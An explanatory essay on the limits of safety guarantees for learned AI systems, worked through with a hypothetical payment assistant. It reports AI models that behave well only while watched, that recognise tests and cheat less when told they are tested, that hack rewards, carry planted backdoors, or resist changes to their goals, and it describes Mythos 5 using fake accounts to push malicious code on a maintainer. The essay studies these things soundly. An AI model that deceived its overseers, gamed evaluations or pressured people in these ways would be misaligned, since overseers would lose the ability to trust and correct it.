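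A tester who can also read the parameters has a better chance of finding a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant one in two simple kinds of network that stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The developer runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. These proofs need stronger assumptions about particular mathematical problems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that work from 2024 extended the idea to a class of neural networks and language models, also under strong assumptions. It also finds that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can do better than the developer who holds it.

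A bound from fresh tests still holds for a network with a backdoor, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur in the test distribution. But applying the bound to the network in use assumes that inputs still come from that distribution, and an attacker with the key breaks this assumption by choosing them. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that honest training produces backdoors. It matters most to a company that buys its assistant from a supplier it doesn't trust.

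Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences. The buyer could demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers, but this doesn't help if the buyer relies on the supplier to design the procedure. The buyer could also train the network a little further, but a backdoor based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

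Two later papers study when a buyer can disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible, depending on the true labels. For example, if the correct answers satisfy $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$, the buyer can pick a random $r$, run the network on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and subtract the second output from the first. The network then never receives the attacker's input. Nobody has shown that consent to payments has a structure like this, which would let the buyer work out the answer for one invoice from the answers for randomly changed ones.

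*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning for some classes of function, but impossible for classes rich enough to hide how a program works. For payments, checking the owner's signature outside the network avoids the problem, because a backdoor in the network does not help anyone forge that signature.

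### Tests that share a cause

The limit from the rule of three depends on the number of independent tests. Suppose the company made its million test cases by changing names and dates in 1,000 real invoices. If the assistant treats all versions of an invoice alike, the company has run only 1,000 independent tests. The limit then rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand, or 30,000 wrong payments a day.

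In the discussion of Soares's post for MIRI, Manfred described a more troubling form of dependence between trials. Whatever its goals, an AI has good reason to please people who will delete it if it doesn't. Its good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised. Manfred added that further trials "are not independent and so don't accumulate well".

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced an assistant that respects consent only while it believes someone is watching. This assistant and a trustworthy one would both pass every supervised test, so after a million passes the chance is still 10%. The same tests would almost certainly expose a careless assistant that fails once in a thousand cases. With the network fixed, the test cases can still be independent, and the bound on supervised failures still holds, but it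 does not extend to unsupervised payments.

Cotra describes how training might produce such a system. In one example, a model for designing drugs learns early in training that understanding physics and chemistry nearly always earns approval, and it comes to pursue that understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about its situation to work out that its trainers would change this goal if they noticed it. It then behaves exactly as they want until it is out of their control. Cotra reports that optimists doubt advanced models will have long-term goals, while pessimists think such goals are a natural way to do well on complex tasks.

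Jacob Cannell replied to Manfred that developers could test AIs in a simulated world without letting them know they had creators. Manfred thought this would work for self-driving cars, but that an AI meant to do physics research or deal with people in many different ways would need a far more realistic simulation, and a flaw in it might reveal to the AI that it was being tested. Cannell answered that developers control how fast the AIs run and what they know, and could test small populations of AIs that had only ancient knowledge.

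Companies do not build today's assistants that way, because a model trained on web text has read about AI companies and their tests. In April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activities.

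The better a system can tell tests from real use, the larger the minimum distance between the two distributions also becomes. Suppose the assistant classifies 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests. The set of cases it classifies as tests has probability 0.9 under the test distribution and 0.1 under the real one, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.8. The first bound then allows the assistant to fail on 80% of payments.

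The tests that the assistant did not recognise as tests are still useful. In this example, it took 100,000 of the million test cases for real payments. If it handled all of them correctly, and they resemble real payments in other ways, its failure rate on payments it believes are real is at most about 30 in a million. Tests copied from real requests are therefore more useful than tests that look invented. But the company has to know how many tests went unrecognised, and it may not be able to find out from the model's written reasoning.

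### Evidence from current models

In AISI's exercise of July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with these edits, yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Even with an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

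Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not know enough about its training to confirm this. That would violate the assumption that the cases seen in testing and in use come from the same distribution. For example, a payment assistant could correctly answer a million questions about consent and still make a payment without consent in the middle of a long job.

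Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and none of their runs. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not say with confidence that the newer models were better aligned. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

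Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have held back if it had believed the targets were real.

A more direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a company whose tests were all as obvious as this one would measure a cheating rate of 7% for a model that otherwise cheats on such tasks 34% of the time.

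Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in the model's internals as well as in its writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed behaviour. Without that information, the audit's results are consistent with very different rates of misbehaviour. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If suspicion is unrelated to how likely a case is to prompt misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour without suspicion is about 1.75 times the measured rate. If the model suspects a test in exactly the cases where it would otherwise misbehave, the audit could find no misbehaviour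 even though the model would misbehave in 43% of cases without that suspicion.

All the bounds so far also assume that the company notices a failure when it happens. If it notices only one failure in ten, a million apparently clean tests limit the failure rate to 30 in a million instead of 3. If it has no idea what share it notices, the tests set no limit. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed one of the four. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by arguing, on bad grounds, that its target was simulated, and they warn that such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor that reads it.

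The evaluation group METR raised this doubt about Anthropic's evidence as a whole. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of that report. They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training, so their agreement gives little assurance about more capable models.

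## Checking that the loss measures what people want

Suppose the bounds hold, the distribution has not shifted, and the payment assistant errs in at most 3 cases in a million. An error here means a disagreement with the labels, which count a past payment as consented to if the owner did not complain within thirty days. If 0.1% of the requests lacked consent and owners complain about only a fifth of those payments, then 0.08% of the labels are wrong, and an assistant that agrees with every label makes 8,000 payments a day without consent.

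For any system and any way of labelling,

$$\Pr[\text{decision wrong}]\le\Pr[\text{decision}\ne\text{label}]+\Pr[\text{label wrong}].$$

Learning theory can limit the first term on the right, here to at most 30 wrong payments a day. It doesn't limit the second term, and training on more cases with the same kind of label doesn't reduce that term. The company has to measure how often the labels are wrong in some other way, for instance by phoning a random sample of owners.

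Even honest feedback may carry too little information about what people want, and Cao proves that this sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that an owner might have any of 1,024 equally likely rules about payments, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits, and that acting on a wrong rule always counts as an error. If the owner's feedback carries at most 4 bits, Cao's formula gives an error rate of at least $1-(4+1)/10$, or 50%, for any learner. The theorem assumes a fixed amount of information, so the minimum falls if the company can ask the same owner more questions and each answer adds information.

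### Rewards that rank policies differently

Wrong scores do more damage when a system learns by searching for actions that score well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and changes its parameters to get more reward. People can't rate every attempt, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give.

A reward model can have a tiny average error and still lead to the worst available choice. Suppose there are a million ways to handle a request, and the reward model scores 999,999 of them correctly, at 0.9 or less. It gives the last one a score of 1, but that option should score 0 because it splits a large unapproved payment into many small ones. If each option appears equally often in the training data, the average error is one in a million. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward picks the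 bad option every time. If the best option's correct score is 0.9, the regret is 0.9, the most it could be. The policy is a million times more likely to choose the bad option than the training data were to contain it, so a bound that multiplies the training error by that ratio gives no protection.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists that the two rank in opposite orders:

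$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two functions.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms. It then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy instead assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean.

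That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing is worth 0.5 by both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 by the proxy, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that this is general. It assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, they rank all the policies in the set identically.

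A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy reward and the true reward increase fastest in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Ruling out every such change requires both to increase fastest in the same direction, in which case they rank all policies the same way. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set, where small changes in every direction are possible.

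Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition their proof needs, that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. The result can apply to a network with finitely many parameter settings, because such a network can express only finitely many policies. However, it shows only that some such proxy exists, and the company's own reward may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a version of Theorem 1 for agents that plan with an imperfect world model.

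Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim that the rewards are hackable better than the claim that they cannot be safely optimized. Two reward functions that differ by one cent on one payment are usually hackable, but training may never reach the policies on which they disagree. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem refutes a company's argument that "any increase in our reward is an improvement", but it does not show that the assistant will do harm.

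Later definitions depend on how bad the outcome is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that regret, which compares a policy with the best one, can't distinguish a disappointing system from a disastrous one. If customers value the best possible assistant at 100 and having no assistant at 60, a regret of 30 gives them an assistant worth 70, which is better than having none, while a regret of 50 gives them one worth 50, which is worse.

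Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world in which everything they had built was gone. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

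In their toy example, the baseline is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is at least half-catastrophic. A safety claim in these terms would be more useful than a limit on regret, but someone still has to know the true values.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments across a wide range of environments and found that optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point often reduced the true reward. Two sets of theorems describe when optimising a proxy destroys true value or fails to add any.

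*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example of a proxy that leaves something out. The designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, but attention is limited, so their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

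Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system keeps raising the proxy, total utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the others are 0. Total utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start. Similarly, a payment assistant rewarded for speed and low fees might first cut pointless delays and then cut the checks that protect consent.

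Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that utility and resource use both rise continuously with every attribute, and that the system eventually maximises the proxy. Its main condition is that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad. Optimising any proxy that omits some attributes eventually drives utility below any given level if and only if this condition holds, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

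They also prove that the loss can be prevented in two ways. If the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly, gains on the proxy are real gains. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers what currently matters most. This works if the system changes the world slowly and sacrifices omitted attributes only where the proxy benefits. Without that last assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately. People must also remain able to change the proxy, and a capable system might resist such changes.

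The second set of theorems concerns errors in the reward. Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. Whether the penalty protects $V$ depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

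"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$ there is a policy whose average reward exceeds $M$ and whose divergence from the original is below $\epsilon$. Suppose the original model produces reward errors above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that errors above a million have probability 1 in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to 1 in 100,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

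If utility is light-tailed, policies with vanishing divergence can therefore earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the reward varies continuously, the best policy's true utility instead grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that rewards confident answers may make its largest errors on the least useful answers.

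They examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random text and text from a chat model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward for a divergence of 13 nats. These results are reassuring about those two models, but not about larger ones or other kinds of reward. The theorem also proves that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 cannot have heavy tails, but it can still be wrong, as in the example of the million ways to handle a request.

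### Judging a system on requirements it has not seen

If no single loss captures what people want, a company might use many. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes a theory of this approach, called Aligned-PAC learning. Each proxy in the theory represents one requirement and consists of a loss $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of cases, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. The learner sees some requirements in training, and the theory concerns how well it does on others.

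The thresholds and separate distributions prevent a system from making up for a dangerous failure with small gains on routine cases. Suppose version A of the assistant pays 1% of ordinary bills late and accepts every forged approval. Version B pays 1.1% late and accepts no forgeries. If forgeries are one case in a million, A has the lower average loss. In Aligned-PAC, paying at most 2% of ordinary bills late and accepting at most 0.1% of forged approvals would be separate requirements. A meets only the first, while B meets both.

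Let $\mathcal T$ be a distribution over requirements. The aim is to find the system $h$ that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn from it:

$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\Big].$$

Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with a single requirement and no threshold.

To check a finished system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first use a smoother score. Let $r_t(h)$ be the system's average loss on requirement $t$, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The score is zero if the system meets the requirement and otherwise the square of the excess. The risk is the average score,

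$$R(h;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\max(r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\big],$$

and the misalignment gap is the risk on all requirements minus the risk on the training ones:

$$G(h)=R(h;\mathcal T)-R(h;\mathcal T_{\mathrm{tr}}).$$

A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a system that fails every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

Theorem 1 says how to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The company draws $N$ fresh requirements from $\mathcal T$, makes $N$ draws from the training requirements, and tests the system on $k$ fresh examples for each, where

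$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\epsilon\right\rceil.$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $N$ is 3,506 and $k$ is 10. The company needs 3,506 fresh requirements and $2\times3{,}506\times10=70{,}120$ examples.

The proof bounds random error and bias separately. Averaging over $N$ requirements keeps the random error in each risk below $\epsilon/4$, by Hoeffding's inequality. To see how bias arises, suppose a system's true loss is exactly at a threshold of one half. Its measured loss on ten examples will sometimes exceed the threshold, and squaring the excess gives an average score of 0.0125 instead of zero. With $k$ examples, the bias is at most $1/(4k)$, which is also at most $\epsilon/4$. The total error is therefore at most $\epsilon/2$ for each risk and $\epsilon$ for the gap.

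The theorem holds for a network of any size or design, provided that the company finished the system before drawing the new requirements. But an accuracy of 0.1 is weak for payments, because the risk on all requirements could be 0.1 even if the training risk and the estimated gap are both zero. The system might then fail completely on a tenth of the requirements, or exceed every limit by 31 percentage points. For an accuracy of 0.01, the company would need about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

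Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a multilevel estimator that tests most requirements on very few examples, then uses a smaller number of more thorough tests to correct the bias. Each correction compares the score from a set of examples with the average of the scores from the set's two halves. Most of the random error cancels, so a few thorough tests are enough. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

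With the constants in the proof, the multilevel method needs fewer examples than the simple method only at very high accuracy, when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0015. At that threshold, both methods need about 20 billion examples. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the multilevel method needs about 4.05 million.

A third test resembles the rule of three. If the system meets every sampled requirement, the company can conclude that few requirements are violated by more than a margin $\gamma$. The table compares the methods at 95% confidence.

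| Method | What it establishes | Fresh requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimator | Misalignment gap to within 0.1 | 3,506 | 70,120 |
| Multilevel estimator | Misalignment gap to within 0.1 | about 1.05 million | about 4.05 million |
| Every sampled requirement passes | At most 10% of requirements exceed their limit by more than 10 percentage points | 60 | 2,100 |

Tightening the last row to 1% of requirements and a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take 600 requirements and about 208 million examples.

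### Combining models to meet every training requirement

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method for training, proxy-boosting, combines many models:

1. Give all $n$ training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of their losses.
3. Test it on a fresh example for each requirement, and shift weight towards the requirements on which it did worst relative to the limit.
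4. Repeat for $B$ rounds. For each case, the finished system picks one of the $B$ models at random.

The theorem makes two assumptions. Some model in the class must meet almost every requirement with a slack of at least $\gamma$, which is a form of realizability. And whatever the weights, training must find a model whose weighted loss is within some $\xi<\gamma$ of the best. Let $\rho=\gamma-\xi$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the combined system meets every training requirement if

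$$B\ge\frac{32\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}.$$

With 1,000 requirements, $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$, this means training about 31,700 models. Strict requirements greatly increase the number, because a loss can't be negative and so the slack $\rho$ can't exceed the smallest threshold. If one requirement allows the assistant to accept at most 0.1% of forgeries, $\rho$ is at most 0.001 and the number rises to more than 300 million. That many models are enough for the proof to hold. Far fewer might work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

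The guarantee also applies to the average over the models, so a limit of 0.2% could be met even if one model in a thousand accepted every forged approval it saw.

The theorem also does not cover requirements outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before success on them carries over to others. They note that for a finite class of models, the union bound gives a number if one knows each expected loss exactly. For the network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits, that number is about 3.9 trillion for an accuracy of 0.1. Testing on fresh requirements takes far fewer requirements, just as testing on fresh cases took far fewer cases.

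### Where the requirements come from

All these guarantees are relative to $\mathcal T$, the distribution of what people intend, which a company would have to build because nobody can look it up. Suppose the company's staff write 7,000 requirements, choose half at random for training and keep the other half for the test. The two halves resemble each other because the same people wrote them, and the theorem holds for the requirements that these people tend to write. If none of them thought of an owner who approves a payment under threat, both halves leave out that case, and the assistant can pass every test and still fail in it.

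The probabilities assigned to the requirements matter as much as the list itself. Suppose "never empty a customer's account" has a probability of one in 10,000. A total failure on it adds only 0.0001 to the risk, and a test with 3,506 fresh requirements has a 70% chance of leaving it out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua designed the separate requirements so that averaging over cases would not hide rare hazards, but averaging over requirements can still hide them. The company can give more weight to requirements that are dangerous to violate, but only if it recognises them.

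Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that a large collection of near-duplicates may miss important parts of a task. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements and look for gaps. A fixed generator with independent random numbers would satisfy the sampling assumption, because $\mathcal T$ would be defined as whatever the generator produces. The company would still have to show that the generator's output represents what owners want. The generator might also miss the same things as the system under test, especially if both learned from similar data.

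The approach still has advantages over a single loss. People find it easier to write a hundred specific requirements than one formula for good conduct, and a system that has only learned to satisfy the wording of its training requirements may well fail on new ones. Such a failure is strong evidence against the system even if $\mathcal T$ is imperfect, but a pass is weaker evidence because it depends on how well $\mathcal T$ covers what people care about. The company could partly measure this coverage by asking outsiders, such as fraud investigators and customers, to write requirements without seeing the existing list.

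### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Six years earlier, the same two researchers and a colleague had reached a more comforting conclusion in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020). The paper distinguishes two ways a system can cause a catastrophe. In strategic misalignment, the learner changes the world while it optimises its reward. In the paper's example, self-driving cars learn on real roads from a reward for safety, smoothness and driving at the legal speed. They eventually stop, wait for the confused passengers to get out, lock the doors and drive away empty. In agnostic misalignment, the learner does not change the world during training, and the harm comes later as a side effect. The example is an online film service that learned its viewers' tastes and encouraged binge viewing.

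They argued that side effects of the second kind come with every technology and are not a problem of AI. They then proved that learning from a fixed set of data, which covered most of the machine learning then in use, is never strategic. Their definition uses a verifier that checks whether a sequence of world states is acceptable, without access to the system's actions. The learner trains in a "buffered environment", such as a simulator, and is non-strategic if the resulting states there are acceptable with high probability.

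The proof is short. When a system learns from data, each state is a stored example with its label, and each action is the system's answer, which doesn't affect which example comes next. The verifier therefore sees the same states whatever the system has learned, so data that were acceptable at the start remain acceptable.

This shows that training on stored invoices can't change the invoices, but not whether the resulting assistant respects consent. An assistant that has learned to pay every invoice, forged or not, is non-strategic by this definition, because the verifier never sees the payments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a system could do harm after release, but they class that harm as a side effect or malicious use. The 2026 paper instead defines alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. One of its first examples, a cow detector that fails on sand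 because its training images showed cows on grass, would have counted as agnostic under the 2020 definition.

The 2020 paper's second theorem, for reinforcement learning, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. If people watch 300 independent runs in the simulator and find all of them acceptable, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs are unacceptable. The theorem assumes that a person who watches a run can always tell whether it is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt this, because a chatbot rewarded for making people happy might slowly make them less intelligent, and nobody watching would notice. They call reinforcement learning in the real world categorically unsafe.

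Developers now train large models partly on stored text and partly by reinforcement learning. Training on stored text fits the 2020 theorem about data. Whether reinforcement learning does depends on what counts as a state. When a model answers a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, the model does not affect which problem comes next. In 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described this case as ordinary learning over a distribution of tasks, treating everything the model writes before its answer as part of the loss.

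An agent that sends messages, reads the replies and runs programs is different, because each action changes what it sees next. If the company treats the whole episode as part of the loss, the theorem about data still applies, but only because the verifier can no longer see anything the agent did. If the replies count as states, the theorem no longer applies, and the company needs the simulator and the human observer. Both are fragile for current models. The supposedly simulated exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies were not buffered, and a person who watches thousands of steps of an agent's work may miss the one that matters. The 2020 distinction is still useful for deciding where training may take place, but its proof of safety does not extend to agents trained this way.

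### When the things people want conflict

The methods so far assume that what people want is at least consistent. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some of the most serious decisions it is not. Eckersley draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain conditions that most people find compelling. One version has four:

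- Some population of equally well-off people with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- Equality can outweigh the advantage of a few: for any well-off group there is some larger, worse-off group such that spreading welfare equally over everyone, at any chosen level between the two, is at least as good.
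- If two populations are the same size and the first is perfectly equal, with everyone in it better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

A numerical example shows the contradiction. Suppose that everyone in A, the excellent population in the first condition, has welfare 100, and that lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living. Now suppose everyone in A is raised to 101 and a very large number of people at 1 are added. By the second condition, the result is at least as good as A. By the third, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good as that result. By the fourth, the same number of people at 3 is better than the population at 2, and so better than A. But by the first condition, A is at least as good as any population at 3.

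Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems, such as those that allocate medical care or control weapons, should not maximise a single objective function. Learning the function from people doesn't avoid the problem, because any complete ranking must break at least one of the conditions. Eckersley recommends systems that are explicitly uncertain about some comparisons, and proves a minimum level for this uncertainty. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons in the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to take power from others.

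One reply is to give up the first condition. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2008 that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. If he is right, an objective function can satisfy the other three conditions. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build one side of an unsettled dispute into a machine. That is a reason for caution about who decides, but in giving it Eckersley concedes that the theorem rules out only objective functions that satisfy all four conditions together. People who make these decisions without any AI face the same conflict.

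The theorem also matters little for a narrow safety claim, such as that every payment matches a signed approval, because proving it doesn't require ranking populations. It matters more for a company that claims its system optimises human welfare, and it shows how Aligned-PAC could fail even with a perfect list of requirements. If the company turned the four comparisons into requirements for a system that ranks outcomes, no system could meet them all, and the assumption behind proxy-boosting would be false. A system that answered each comparison separately could meet all four, but its preferences would form a circle.

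## Proving guarantees for agents that learn as they act

Suppose the company has found a reward that measures exactly what owners want, and lets the payment assistant keep learning after release. The assistant's decisions then change the cases it receives. If it pays a forged invoice, the forger sends more, and a supplier whose invoices it keeps refusing may stop delivering. Its cases are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the earlier bounds on average error do not apply. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) bounds the gap between an agent's performance in training and in use, but assumes that training consists of independent episodes. An assistant that serves the same customers for years has only one long episode.

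### Regret and the two buttons

Regret avoids this difficulty by comparing whole histories. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the regret over $T$ steps is

$$R_T=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The maximum is the expected total the best policy would have achieved if it had acted from the start, and the other term is the learner's expected total. Regret is sublinear if $R_T/T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, for example when $R_T = \sqrt T$. Each policy faces the cases that its own actions bring about, so the definition doesn't require independent samples.

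Some theorems use an easier comparison, judging the learner against the best policy only in situations the learner has already reached. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that has ruined everything then counts as a success, because no action would do better from there. What "no regret" means in a safety claim therefore depends on which comparison the claim uses.

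With the stricter definition, sublinear regret is sometimes impossible. For example, an agent might have two buttons, A and B, and be in one of two possible worlds. In one, A earns a reward of 1 at every step and B ends all reward forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped.

1. Before its first press, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the worlds. So the probability $p$ that it presses A first is the same in both.
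2. In the world where B is fatal, it presses B first with probability $1-p$ and loses everything. Its regret there is at least $(1-p)T$.
3. In the world where A is fatal, its regret is at least $pT$.
4. These add up to $T$, so in one of the worlds the regret is at least $T/2$.

An agent that refuses to press either button earns nothing and has a regret of $T$ in both worlds. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence. Kosoy (2019) gives this example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to $T$. She adds that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying actions at random. For the payment assistant, a trap might be a request to replace an owner's signing key, if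 a thief could then move the owner's savings to where they can't be recovered.

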